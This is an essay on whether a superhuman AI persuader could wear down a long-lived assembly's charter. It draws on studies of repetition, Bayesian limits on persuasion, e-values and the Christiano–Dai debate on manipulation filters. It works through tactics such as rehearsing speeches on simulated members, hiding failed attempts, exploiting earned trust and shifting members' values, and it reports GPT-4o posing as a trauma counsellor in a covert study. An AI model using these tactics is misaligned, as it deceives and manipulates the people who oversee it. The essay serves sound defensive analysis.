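Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested whether statements keep seeming truer the more often people read them. In their second experiment, 57 people read obscure trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times, and a week later rated how true the statements seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those read once 4.26, and those read nine times 4.78. The average rose only to 4.87 at 27 readings, and the gains beyond nine were not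 statistically significant.

Hassan and Barber describe the pattern as logarithmic, meaning the k-th exposure adds roughly 1/k as much as the first. If the chance of repeal from each attempt shrank at the same rate, the total risk would grow extremely slowly. The comparison is loose, since a truth rating is not a probability of repeal, and ratings on a six-point scale cannot rise forever. But it suggests that repetition alone would be a slow way to get a charter repealed.

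*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists studies that found the effect beyond trivia, in opinions and moral judgements, which are closer to what an assembly would debate. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found it a month after people had first read the statements.

Repetition can also backfire when people notice its purpose. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put the same sentence about small loans reducing poverty into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the speaker and their belief in the sentence. Psychologists call this resistance reactance. A meta-analysis cited by Hassan and Barber found a similar pattern in advertising,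 where people like an advertisement more over about ten exposures and then start to like it less. A persuader could avoid some of this resistance by varying its words and its messengers.

Warning people in advance seems to do little to stop repetition from making statements more believable. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and put the average effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations. Telling people beforehand that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. The effect averaged only 0.10 in studies that asked people to judge each statement when they first read it, although this protection may wear off after about two days. When experimenters indicated that particular claims were false, repetition on average made those claims *less*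 believable, but this comparison does not adjust for other differences between the studies, and simple "false" labels had no reliable effect.

An assembly would thus gain little from a permanent warning that its adviser may mislead it. It would probably gain more if members assessed each claim when they first heard it and kept a record of the false ones. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude had caught it arguing for something they were confident was wrong.

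### Pressure on an AI model

An assembly might ask AI models of its own to check the persuader's case, but those models can be persuaded too. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 216 medical cases that it had diagnosed correctly. They then told it ten times in a row that they believed it was wrong, without adding any medical information. The model abandoned its correct answer at least once in 22.7% of the cases. Across the several kinds of pressure they tried, the first change typically came between the fourth and sixth rounds.

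This result comes from a model, and people may behave quite differently. It still clearly illustrates the floor premise, because the same message could fail three times and work on the fourth. A constant risk of about 2.5% per round would produce the same total, with the first change coming at about round five on average. The actual average under bare disagreement was 4.6.

Most of those changes were brief, and the model often returned to its original answer. When the researchers named a specific wrong answer, the model changed its answer in fewer cases (16%), but the changes lasted longer. In a related test, the model gave up 24.1% of its correct answers when it was told that a hospital review committee favoured a wrong one. Adding that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original diagnosis cut this to 1.3%. The model had no way to check the guideline, so a persuader could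 presumably also claim that a guideline supported a wrong answer.

### From the laboratory to the assembly

Researchers disagree about what the experiments imply for persuasion outside them. Linch's best guess is that AI's ability to persuade, broadly defined, lies somewhere between that of a median human and that of a median professional, well below what the contest with the debaters suggests. Linch's definition includes building relationships, founding ideologies and shaping what a whole society takes for granted, as well as winning a 14-minute chat. Linch also gives more weight to the modest effects visible in the world than to results from contrived settings. Giving away a few pence of a £1 bonus, for instance, may reveal little about larger decisions.

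Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, attributes the gap to attention. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas campaigners first have to get people's attention. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* also concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, and calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions.

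Laboratory results may also understate how persuasive AI can be, because ethics rules forbid much of what a real persuader would try. Linch describes a covert study on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In that study, GPT-4o ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, compared with about the 78th in an OpenAI test that imitated the forum. The model in the covert study invented identities for itself, including a trauma counsellor.

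People's limited attention is a weak defence for the charter, because the members of an assembly would consult their adviser every working day and it would not have to compete to be heard. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects the usual picture of a persuader as a salesman for this reason. It argues that people will believe a future AI because it has been useful and right, and because those who check everything it tells them will fall behind those who don't. In its example, a politician ignores the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, the state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen. When the AI later says something false in the same helpful tone as its true advice, nothing prompts the politician to examine it.

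No experiment has tested this over years, but some of the evidence fits. Carrillo and colleagues found that trust in AI models was the strongest predictor of how much people said their opinions had changed, although trusting people may be more willing to report a change. In the quiz, people did not become significantly less likely to follow Claude on questions where it argued for the right answer. They had many chances to catch Claude misleading them, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time, but an assembly would have almost no chance to catch an adviser that was right for ten years and misled it once.

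If the earned-trust argument is correct, the chance that each attempt succeeds could rise over the charter's lifetime, even while the members became better at resisting salesmen. But a persuader trusted for its record would risk that record each time it pushed for repeal, so it would have to wait for a good moment and try rarely, perhaps only once. The argument therefore supports a high chance of success on a few attempts better than it supports a fixed chance on endless ones.

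All of these studies tested systems far less persuasive than the superhuman persuader assumed in the argument for repeal, and people's resistance to a weaker persuader puts no upper limit on what a stronger one could do. Even if researchers could test such a system and it failed n times in comparable trials without succeeding, they could say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt was below about 3/n. To show that a charter facing one attempt a year met its limit of about one in 4,700, they would need about 14,000 failures in a row, against assemblies like the real one and with stakes as high. Experiments also could not prove that the chance of success never falls below some floor, because it might hold steady for 14,000 attempts and fall afterwards.

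## How far evidence can move a careful reasoner

Mathematicians have proved that the chance of repeal per attempt has no minimum above zero if the person holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. However many attempts a persuader makes, the chance of ever convincing this person cannot exceed a limit that depends on how doubtful they were at the start and how sure they must be before they act. The proof answers an old worry about researchers who keep collecting data until they get the result they want.

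### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

In the 1930s, Joseph Rhine's laboratory at Duke University tested people for extrasensory perception. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, recounts that the laboratory stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked statistically significant, and then combined the subjects' scores. Anyone who guesses for long enough will have a lucky run, and stopping the test at the peak of that run makes luck look like talent.

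"Significant" usually means that the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tested hypothesis is true. A researcher who fixes the amount of data in advance and tests once will reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. If the researcher tests ten times at even intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of rejecting it at least once is about 19%, and with 100 tests it is about 37%. With no limit on the number of tests, it is 100%, because the gap between the data and the hypothesis, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed level. According to *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013), the statistician Anscombe named this "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

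Researchers can innocently check their results while they are still collecting data. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2025) describe a psychologist who needs an hour to test each subject and naturally looks at the results after every few subjects. They list this habit among the causes of the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to replicate.

If an assembly agreed to repeal its charter whenever a study reached the 5% significance level, a persuader would have at least a 5% chance of winning repeal with a single study, even if the claim being tested were false. If the persuader ran independent studies of a false claim, the chance of at least one false positive would exceed 50% by the 14th.

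### A ceiling that ignores the number of attempts

At a forum in 1959, a participant asked Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian statistician, whether someone who kept sampling long enough could mislead Bayesians in the same way. Savage thought this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine, because no one can be sure of reaching data that justify an unjustifiable conclusion. In their 1996 paper *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld worked out how unlikely it is.

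Suppose a member of the assembly gives probability p to the claim that the charter should go, and will vote for repeal if that probability ever reaches q. Sort the futures in which this happens by when it first happens: after the first piece of evidence, after the second, and so on. In each group the member's probability has just reached at least q, so by the member's own reckoning the claim is true in at least a fraction q of that group. Adding up all the groups gives

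P(ever convinced and claim true) ≥ q × P(ever convinced)

The left side cannot be larger than the probability that the claim is true, which is p. Dividing by q gives the first bound:

P(ever convinced) ≤ p/q

The second bound covers the case that worries the drafters, in which the charter should stay. In each group the claim is false in at most a fraction 1 − q of the futures, so the probability that the member is convinced and the claim is false is at most (1 − q) × p/q. The claim is false with probability 1 − p, and dividing by that gives

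P(ever convinced, if the claim is false) ≤ (p/q) × (1 − q)/(1 − p)

If a member starts out 5% confident that the charter should be repealed and needs to reach 95% to be convinced, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5.3%. If the charter should in fact stay, the chance is at most 0.28%, or one in 361. That limit covers all of the persuader's attempts combined. If 0.28% were the chance per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of convincing the member.

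| Starting probability | Probability needed for repeal | Highest chance of ever being convinced | Highest chance if the charter should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 5.3% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 99% | 5.1% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 95% | 32% | 2.3% |

Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% hardly changes the overall chance of repeal, but it cuts the chance of a mistaken repeal to about a fifth of what it was. A strict standard of proof therefore does little to hinder a sound case for repeal, provided that new evidence keeps arriving.

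The ceiling exists because a Bayesian cannot expect to be persuaded. If a member at 5% thought tomorrow's report would probably move them to 20%, they should have moved already. They can give the report a one-in-five chance of doing so only if they expect to fall to 1.25% otherwise, because the possible results, weighted by probability, must average 5%. A report that could have convinced the member but didn't is evidence for the charter. Each failed attempt therefore leaves the persuader further from its goal, and the chance of success per attempt cannot stay above any fixed positive level indefinitely.

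### Betting against a hypothesis

These bounds depend on a starting probability, and the members of an assembly will not share one. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville published a result that gives similar protection without a starting probability. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavorable games. Ville's inequality caps the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $b at 1/b, no matter how long the gambler plays or how cleverly they choose their bets and when to quit.

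Statisticians can measure the evidence against a hypothesis by betting against it. An e-value is the payout of a gambler's $1 bet against the hypothesis, on terms that would make the average payout at most $1 if the hypothesis were true. A payout of $20 means that either the hypothesis is wrong or the gambler got lucky in a way that happens at most one time in 20. The gambler can stake the winnings on the next experiment, so the e-values of successive experiments multiply.

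The one-in-361 figure comes from Ville's inequality. To move someone from 5% to 95%, the evidence has to be 361 times as probable if the charter should be dropped as if it should be kept. That ratio rises and falls exactly like the money of a gambler betting against the charter.

Ramdas and Wang give a small example of the advantage of betting over p-values. A coin lands heads seven times in eight tosses, ending with five heads in a row. If the experimenter planned to toss it eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop at five heads in a row, it is 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who sees only the tosses cannot tell which p-value is right. But a gambler who bet half their money on heads each time, at even odds, would have turned $1 into $8.54 under either plan.

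Ville's inequality sets only an upper limit on the chance that the gambler's money reaches the target when the claim is false. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculated how far below that limit the true chance lies. When the money is a likelihood ratio, as in the charter example, part of the gap arises because the money tends to jump past the target instead of landing on it. The rest depends on the chance that the money would never reach the target even if the claim were true. If the evidence were so weak that a sound case for repeal would fail half the time, the chance of a mistaken repeal would be at most half what Ville's inequality allows, or about 0.14%.

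### An evidence rule for the assembly

An assembly could base a rule of evidence on this. Suppose the persuader wants to edit grief out of future children and argues that most people who try a reversible drug with the same effect choose to stay on it. The charter's defenders reply that at most half would. The assembly gives the persuader one unit of capital. Before each volunteer decides, the persuader may bet half its capital, at even odds, that the volunteer will stay on the drug. The bet multiplies its capital by 1.5 if the volunteer stays and by 0.5 if the volunteer quits. The assembly accepts the claim if the capital ever reaches 1,000 units.

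If three-quarters of people stay on the drug, the persuader reaches 1,000 after about 55 volunteers on average. If only half do, 50 volunteers will typically leave it with less than a thousandth of its stake. Its chance of ever reaching 1,000 is then at most 0.1%, even if it continues for all 500 years. That limit holds even if the persuader checks the results whenever it likes, pauses for a decade, and recruits more volunteers because the last group was encouraging.

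Shafer sets out rules that such a scheme needs:

- The persuader has to place each bet before the outcome is known.
- It may never add fresh capital after a loss.
- If it runs several series of bets, it has to report the total it ended with, divided by the total it started with.
- If it carries on betting, what counts is the money it has left, not the most it ever had.

The ban on fresh capital matters for an assembly whose members retire. Suppose the target is 361, the membership changes every 20 years, and each new membership forgets the record and gives the persuader a new unit of capital. The risk of accepting a false claim could then rise from 0.28% to 6.7% over 25 memberships. The third rule covers many advocates. If 1,000 of them start with one unit each, and one reaches 1,000 while the rest lose everything, their total has not grown.

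Someone who wants to keep the charter could also sabotage a shared account by posing as an advocate of repeal and losing the money on purpose. Ramdas and Wang consider how this can happen without intent, when one scientist's e-value of zero wipes out all the evidence that others have gathered. They propose holding back half the capital from every bet, so that no single experiment can destroy more than half of it. A saboteur could still halve it many times, so the assembly would have to control who may bet.

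Limiting false alarms doesn't by itself discourage people from gambling on one. Ramdas and Wang describe a drug company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of succeeding by accident. If approval would earn $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial, but if approval would earn $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and does. The regulator can prevent this by capping the company's earnings at the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, so that a useless drug makes no profit on average. An assembly cannot easily copy this for a final repeal, because the persuader gets everything it wants at once, and one that cares enough about the outcome will try even with a 0.1% chance of success.

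### What the reasoner can get wrong

All these guarantees assume that the reasoner has judged correctly how probable the evidence was. Suppose a member treats each new expert report in favour of repeal as twice as likely to appear if the charter should go. Nine such reports will raise the member's confidence in repeal from 5% to 96%. But if the adviser could have commissioned the same reports whether or not the charter should go, they should not have changed the member's confidence at all. The member's arithmetic is correct, but the 0.28% figure does not apply, because it was calculated on the assumption that the reports' appearance depends on whether the charter should go.

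The statistician Peter Armitage raised this difficulty with Savage at the 1959 forum. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes him accepting that a Bayesian's conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule. But if someone had deliberately stopped once the data were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." A Bayesian can answer that the data mean the same thing whenever the researcher stopped, as long as the researcher hands over all of them. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) shows that this answer fails when a researcher repeats an experiment until one result falls where they want it, then reports that result as if it were the only one. E-values fail in the same case, so a persuader that chooses what the assembly sees can get around either kind of bound.

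A reasoner can also go wrong by leaving the true answer out of the options being compared. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove, 2019) compares two questions about an effect that is really zero. If the choice is between "no effect" and "some effect", the evidence tends to build up for "no effect", and a researcher waiting for it to favor "some effect" will probably never see that happen. If the choice is only between a positive and a negative effect, the evidence drifts back and forth, and a patient researcher can stop when it favors the desired answer.

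The p/q bound still holds for the second question, even though a member who starts at 50% is certain to reach 95% eventually if the true effect is exactly zero. The bound gives that member at most a 53% chance of ever reaching 95%, but this is an average over all the effects the member thought possible, and the member gave no probability to an effect of exactly zero. An assembly is in this position if it asks only whether repeal would make people better or worse off, and repeal would in fact make no difference.

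Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld found a stranger exception. The proof adds up infinitely many groups of futures, which is valid only if probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, required this only for finite lists.

Suppose a sealed box contains a positive whole number. If the charter should go, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the charter should stay, every number is equally likely, so each must have probability zero. Ordinary probability theory rules this out because an endless list of zeros adds up to zero rather than one, but the weaker rule allows it. A member who is 5% confident that the charter should go will become certain of it after opening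 the box, *whatever number is inside*, because that number had a positive probability if the charter should go and zero probability if it should stay.

This is hardly a problem for an actual assembly, which will hear finitely many messages of finite length. It is still a reason for caution about method, because statisticians often start from a "flat" prior, which treats every value on an endless scale as equally likely, and such priors can fail in similar ways.

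### Votes that depend on more than belief

Even a member who handles evidence perfectly has to decide how confident to be before voting for repeal, and a persuader can try to lower that threshold instead of offering evidence. Requiring 95% confidence makes sense if a mistaken repeal would be 19 times as bad as mistakenly keeping the charter. If the persuader convinces the member that the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough, and the maximum chance of a mistaken repeal rises from 0.28% to 5.3%. If the persuader convinces the member that delay is 19 times as bad as a mistaken repeal, perhaps because billions of people will suffer needlessly in the meantime, 5% is enough, and the member will vote for repeal that day without having heard any evidence that the charter is wrong.

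Members can also vote against their beliefs. One may be 95% sure that the charter should stay and still trade a vote for a hospital in their district, or give in because the question has come up every month for 30 years. Another may be afraid of being the last to hold out. None of this changes the probability the member would give if asked, so a limit on how far that probability can move doesn't stop them from changing their vote. Over many attempts, the chance that fatigue or trade changes a vote could easily stay above some fixed minimum each time, even where the chance of a change in belief does not.

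Moral arguments fit the mathematics badly. The drug trial can measure how many volunteers stay on the drug, but a persuader could win every bet about the trial without showing that humanity would be better off without grief. To judge that claim, a Bayesian needs to know how much more probable the argument is if its conclusion is true than if it is false. One member might say ten times more probable and another no more probable at all, and no experiment could settle which is right. Ramdas and Wang similarly complain that Bayesian testing in general can fully convince the person who chose the starting probabilities and nobody else.

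Bayes's theorem also assumes a reasoner who already sees everything that follows from their beliefs. A pure argument contains no new facts, so it could not change such a person's mind. It can change real people's minds because they had not noticed what their beliefs imply, or because they missed a flaw in a long chain of steps. The p/q bound does not cover either kind of change.

Finally, the proof holds only if the claim keeps the same meaning throughout the attempts. If "the charter should go" means that repeal would serve what the member values, a persuader that changes those values also changes the claim. As Torges argued about advisers in general, the member will then judge by the new values and approve. The member's probability could go from 5% to 95% this way without any evidence, and every later calculation would be correct.

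## Persuaders who show only their best arguments

Before an AI persuader asks the assembly for a hearing, it can draft 1,000 speeches, test them on simulated members and keep the one that works best. The charter's records will then show only one attempt, because the assembly heard only one speech.

Suppose a typical draft has a 0.1% chance of winning over the assembly, and the simulated members react exactly as the real ones would. A persuader who tests 1,000 unrelated drafts on the simulation has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works before addressing the assembly. Real simulations would be less accurate, and a poor one would pick out speeches that work only on the simulation. But even a rough one would raise each formal attempt's chance of success, and a limit on the number of formal attempts would not prevent this.

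Rehearsal also changes how strongly an argument counts as evidence. The p/q bound still protects a careful reasoner from a persuader that searches for arguments in private, but only if the reasoner takes that search into account.

### The best of ten

Suppose a single search for an argument for repeal succeeds 70% of the time if the charter should go, and 30% of the time if it should stay. Finding an argument in one search then multiplies the odds that repeal is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A member who was 5% confident in repeal should now be 11% confident.

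If the persuader makes ten tries and shows only a favourable argument, that argument looks the same as it would after a single try, but it is almost no evidence that the charter should go. Ten tries will almost certainly produce at least one favourable argument if the charter should go, and there is a 97% chance they will produce one even if it should stay.

| Private tries | Chance of a favourable argument if the charter should go | If it should stay | Odds on repeal multiply by |
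|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 1.78 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 97% | 1.03 |

If the persuader appears at seven hearings, each time with the best of ten arguments, members who take every argument at face value will go from 5% to 95% confidence in repeal, while members who know about the search will go from 5% to 6%. If the charter should stay, the persuader has an 82% chance of finding a favourable argument for all seven hearings, compared with 0.02% if it made only one try per hearing.

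Informed members can still learn much from such a persuader, mostly from its silence. If it has no favourable result to show after ten tries, their odds on repeal should fall by a factor of nearly 4,800. They would learn more if it showed them every result. For example, seeing seven favourable results and three unfavourable ones would raise a member's confidence in repeal from 5% to 61%.

Selection does so much damage here because each argument is either favourable or unfavourable, whereas real arguments also vary in strength. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, showed that the best results from a large sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the results are distributed. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a conclusive, checkable proof if the claim is true, and no chance if it is false.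 Ten attempts will find a proof of a true claim 65% of the time. That proof will be as conclusive as one found on the first attempt, so the search helps the assembly.

### When nobody knows how many tries there were

The members in the example knew there had been ten tries. In practice they would have to guess, which can hurt an honest persuader. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an expert who runs one public test and may then run more in secret. If the listener knows the maximum number of extra tests, the expert can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many meaningless tests and showing all the results, which leaves no room for a hidden one. If the listener is unsure enough of the maximum, the expert cannot prove this, and an expert who would gain from a secret follow-up often does worse than one who could commit to running no more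 tests.

Drug companies have this problem. They register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. The three economists cite a count of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% met the one-year deadline.

An assembly that owned the persuader's computers and logged every draft could count the persuader's attempts, but not those made by an outside persuader or before the logging began.

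Even a listener who allows perfectly for hidden tests can still be swayed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who thinks a product is 50% likely to be good and will buy at 75%. The seller can run some tests in secret, and the buyer knows only the probability of each possible number of tests. If the seller can run ten tests on average, its best plan is to pick a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes just under 5% of the time. The seller repeats this test as often as it can and, if the product ever passes, shows the buyer a single pass.

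Taken at face value, a pass would make the product 95% likely to be good. The buyer allows for the repeated testing, lowers the estimate to exactly 75%, and buys. The seller makes a sale two-thirds of the time overall, and one-third of the time when the product is bad. These are the highest rates the p/q bound allows for a buyer who starts at 50% and needs 75%. So the bound still holds when the buyer knows about the search, but a persuader free to design its own tests can reach it. Arieli and Stewart's result assumes that the listener may draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure. Under Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's stricter assumptions, the persuader sometimes falls short of the bound.

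### Why a long list of arguments can persuade

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) ask how an argument can persuade anyone when the persuader thinks in private and can keep quiet about thoughts that went against their case. In their example, a girl who wants to go to a party tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. Her parents may suspect that she asked several other friends and left out the ones whose parents refused.

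Their answer depends on the persuader's effort. In their model, the persuader's claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the listener will act on it only above some level of confidence. The persuader wants the listener to act either way. Each try takes effort and gives a result that points to the truth with a fixed probability, say seven times in eight. The persuader can hide results but not invent them. After enough failures, it may decide that the claim is probably false and that another try is not worth the effort. A persuader with a false claim gives up more often, so persistence is evidence that the claim is true.

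How much a favourable argument should convince the listener depends on how much the persuader values winning. If winning is worth four times the effort of a try, the persuader stops after one failure, and a single favourable argument should make the listener 87.5% confident. If winning is worth six times the effort, the persuader stops after two failures, and the same argument supports 81% confidence. At eight times or more, it keeps trying until it succeeds, because even when it is sure the claim is false, each try has a one-in-eight chance of success, which is enough to make another try worthwhile. Since it will eventually find a favourable argument whether or not the claim is true, that argument leaves the listener at 50%.

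The listener can respond by requiring two favourable arguments. The persuader then quits if its first try fails, at both four and six times the cost, and two arguments support 97% and 95% confidence respectively. The persuader wins less often, but the listener has better reason to believe it when it does.

This is why the same evidence can deserve more weight from a small environmental group than from a large company, which can afford to keep looking. Felgenhauer and Schulte suspect that economics editors likewise came to need more checks to be convinced as computers made it easier to run extra regressions. The average appendix in the journal *Econometrica* grew from about 6% of a paper in 1985 to 21% in 2009, while the papers nearly doubled in length.

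The number of arguments the listener requires must exceed the persuader's stakes divided by the cost of a try, multiplied by the chance that a try succeeds for a false claim. If the stakes are 1,000 times the cost and the chance is one in eight, the listener must ask for more than 125 arguments. If the assembly will hear only ten, nobody whose stakes are at least 80 times the cost of a try can persuade it, however good their case. An assembly might well want to cap the length of submissions, since the AI in the debating experiments owed its lead to volume. But in this model, the cap also removes the only way an honest advocate with high stakes could show that it was right.

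Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, found a more hopeful result when the persuader can choose how demanding each test is. Private searching then makes persuasion less likely than a public test would, and it leaves the listener better informed. Raising the persuader's stakes also improves decisions, whereas it worsens them when test quality is fixed. The listener can treat a weak test as a sign that the persuader is hiding worse results, so the persuader has to choose a strong one. In *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, Felgenhauer (2017) finds that the persuader runs only one experiment in the persuader's preferred equilibrium.

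Felgenhauer's own paper adds the assumption that following the reasoning behind a recommendation takes the listener effort. In the equilibrium that suits the persuader best, the persuader first looks for a real argument. If it finds none, it sometimes offers an empty one, which the listener sometimes accepts without reading. Occasional checks keep the persuader fairly honest, but some empty arguments get through. An assembly that demanded 126 arguments would probably read few of them closely.

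### When another try costs almost nothing

Felgenhauer and Schulte also show that when tries are free, the persuader can meet any standard, whether or not its claim is true, by continuing until it has enough favourable arguments. The listener knows this, so no number of arguments will persuade them.

AI comes close to this case. If each draft costs a cent and repeal is worth $1 million to the persuader, the formula requires more than 12.5 million favourable arguments, which is more than any assembly could hear. In theory, its members should therefore give no weight to *any* list of arguments that such a persuader could have compiled by searching.

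Real listeners probably would give it some. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory test of an earlier version of the theory in *Strategic Sample Selection*. Volunteers played either researchers, who could select their samples, or evaluators, who decided whether to approve the results. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

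Very strong evidence can keep its value even when searching takes no money or effort. If the seller in Arieli and Stewart's example could run 1,000 tests on average instead of ten, it would need a test that a bad product passes only about one time in 2,000. A trial of the grief drug could meet that standard with enough volunteers, but that would take money and time however easy thinking becomes. A proof that a computer can check could also meet it. It is much harder to name a test for moral arguments that a wrong one would pass only once in 2,000 times.

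### Recognising a selected message

If members can't count the persuader's tries, perhaps their own AI systems can detect them from the result. In 2021 Christiano and Wei Dai debated whether this would work. Christiano expected AI systems to look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect each one was meant to have. Dai imagined an attacker who instructs an AI to talk to Christiano, for years if necessary, until he adopts some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. How would a filter distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about what is right?

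Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. This is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and sends the one it expects to work best. A defender with equal skill can read that message and predict the same effect.

Dai was not satisfied, because the attack he had in mind was a normal-looking conversation about philosophy, optimised to reach a chosen conclusion. It might rest on a false philosophical claim, and neither Christiano nor his AI could find the error unless someone had first worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable, which nobody has done. A false premise about personal identity is harder to check than a false statement about a drug trial, and might go unnoticed for centuries.

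Christiano answered with a simplified case. His AI tries to estimate what he would conclude after ideal reflection, but it can observe only what he concludes in practice, after reading whatever people send him. If the AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker cannot predictably push the AI's estimate in either direction, just as a Bayesian cannot expect new evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose both can predict that a certain message will raise Christiano's confidence in the ideology from 20% to 60%, whether or not he would accept the ideology on reflection. The rise then gives the AI no new evidence, so its estimate stays the same.

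He also considered an attacker who samples a few things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever most favours the ideology. One such message is weak evidence of manipulation, since an honest speaker might have sent it by chance. Christiano argued that after a few of them, the defender would notice that the errors consistently favour the ideology. With ten samples per message, the defender would notice quickly. An honest speaker's remark would fall in the most favourable tenth of ordinary remarks 10% of the time, and the attacker's would fall there about 65% of the time. Three consecutive remarks would all fall there 0.1% of the time for an honest speaker and 28% of the time for the attacker.

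However, an honest advocate of the ideology would show the same pattern, and so would anyone reporting good evidence for it. Christiano conceded that a defender might be unable to tell a suspicious run of messages from a conversation in which the ideology is winning on the merits. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something other people know and the defender and its AI do not, or when the defender wants to rely on other people's judgement anyway. An assembly that consults advisers is usually in one of those positions.

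The defence assumes that the defender can predict people's reactions as well as the attacker can and knows what the attacker knows, including about the other people whose opinions the defender treats as evidence. Without that parity, the defender is in the same position as the member who never heard about the other nine tries. It sees Christiano become more confident, believes that only a sound argument would have had that effect, and raises its own estimate. The attacker can predict this and do it again. Since the persuader is assumed to be superhuman, only a superhuman defender would have parity with it.

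There is also some evidence that a model can argue well but judge arguments poorly. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models debated very well but agreed with people at little better than chance when evaluating dialogues. Those models are now old, and a model that disagrees with people is not necessarily wrong. Still, an assembly should test a defender's judgement directly and not infer it from how well the same model argues. Dai's worry about philosophy would also remain even if attacker and defender were equally good at prediction, because both could foresee exactly how an argument would sway the members without either knowing whether it should.

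Dai also worried about how filters would affect honest people. He described a filter that predicts what he would say if nobody had manipulated him, and flags anything unusual. If he then changed his mind about ethics in a way the filter had not predicted, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. People might also be unable to work together to improve bad filters, since nobody could tell a colleague with a better idea from an attacker.

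Christiano said he had a different filter in mind, one that would judge a message by its effects rather than by whether its author seemed compromised. He also wanted to put off most moral deliberation until the fastest and most dangerous period of AI development was over. In the meantime, people could tell their AI systems not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good, though he was less sure that people would stop arguing about ethics on the internet. The assembly cannot do the same, because the charter exists so that people can spend 500 years deliberating. A rule against learning about ethics from others would defeat that purpose.

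### The price of distrusting every argument

Members could decide to discount everything an AI argues. In the best-of-ten example, they would multiply the odds by 1.03 for each favourable argument, however many tries produced it. This protects them from the persuader, but it also discounts an honest adviser's arguments. Seven arguments, each produced in a single try, should move a member from 5% to 95%, but the discount would leave that member at 6%. If the charter were a mistake, the assembly could not learn this from anyone who used AI to explain why.

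In the peer-reviewed paper *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, the philosopher Ari Deller (2026) argues that the damage would go well beyond one assembly. Developers can easily train AI systems to be persuasive, because people can tell when they have been persuaded. Training systems to be truthful is harder, because people often cannot tell what is true. If persuasive arguments for false conclusions become common, an argument's persuasiveness stops being a sign that it is good. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which removes your reason for thinking a belief true without giving you a reason to think it false. You could hear a sound argument and still not *know* its conclusion.

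In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026), Robin McKenna discusses the paper and repeats Deller's comparison with diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. In the 1990s, manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which passes the same test. Passing then no longer showed that a stone was a diamond, even though every diamond still passed.

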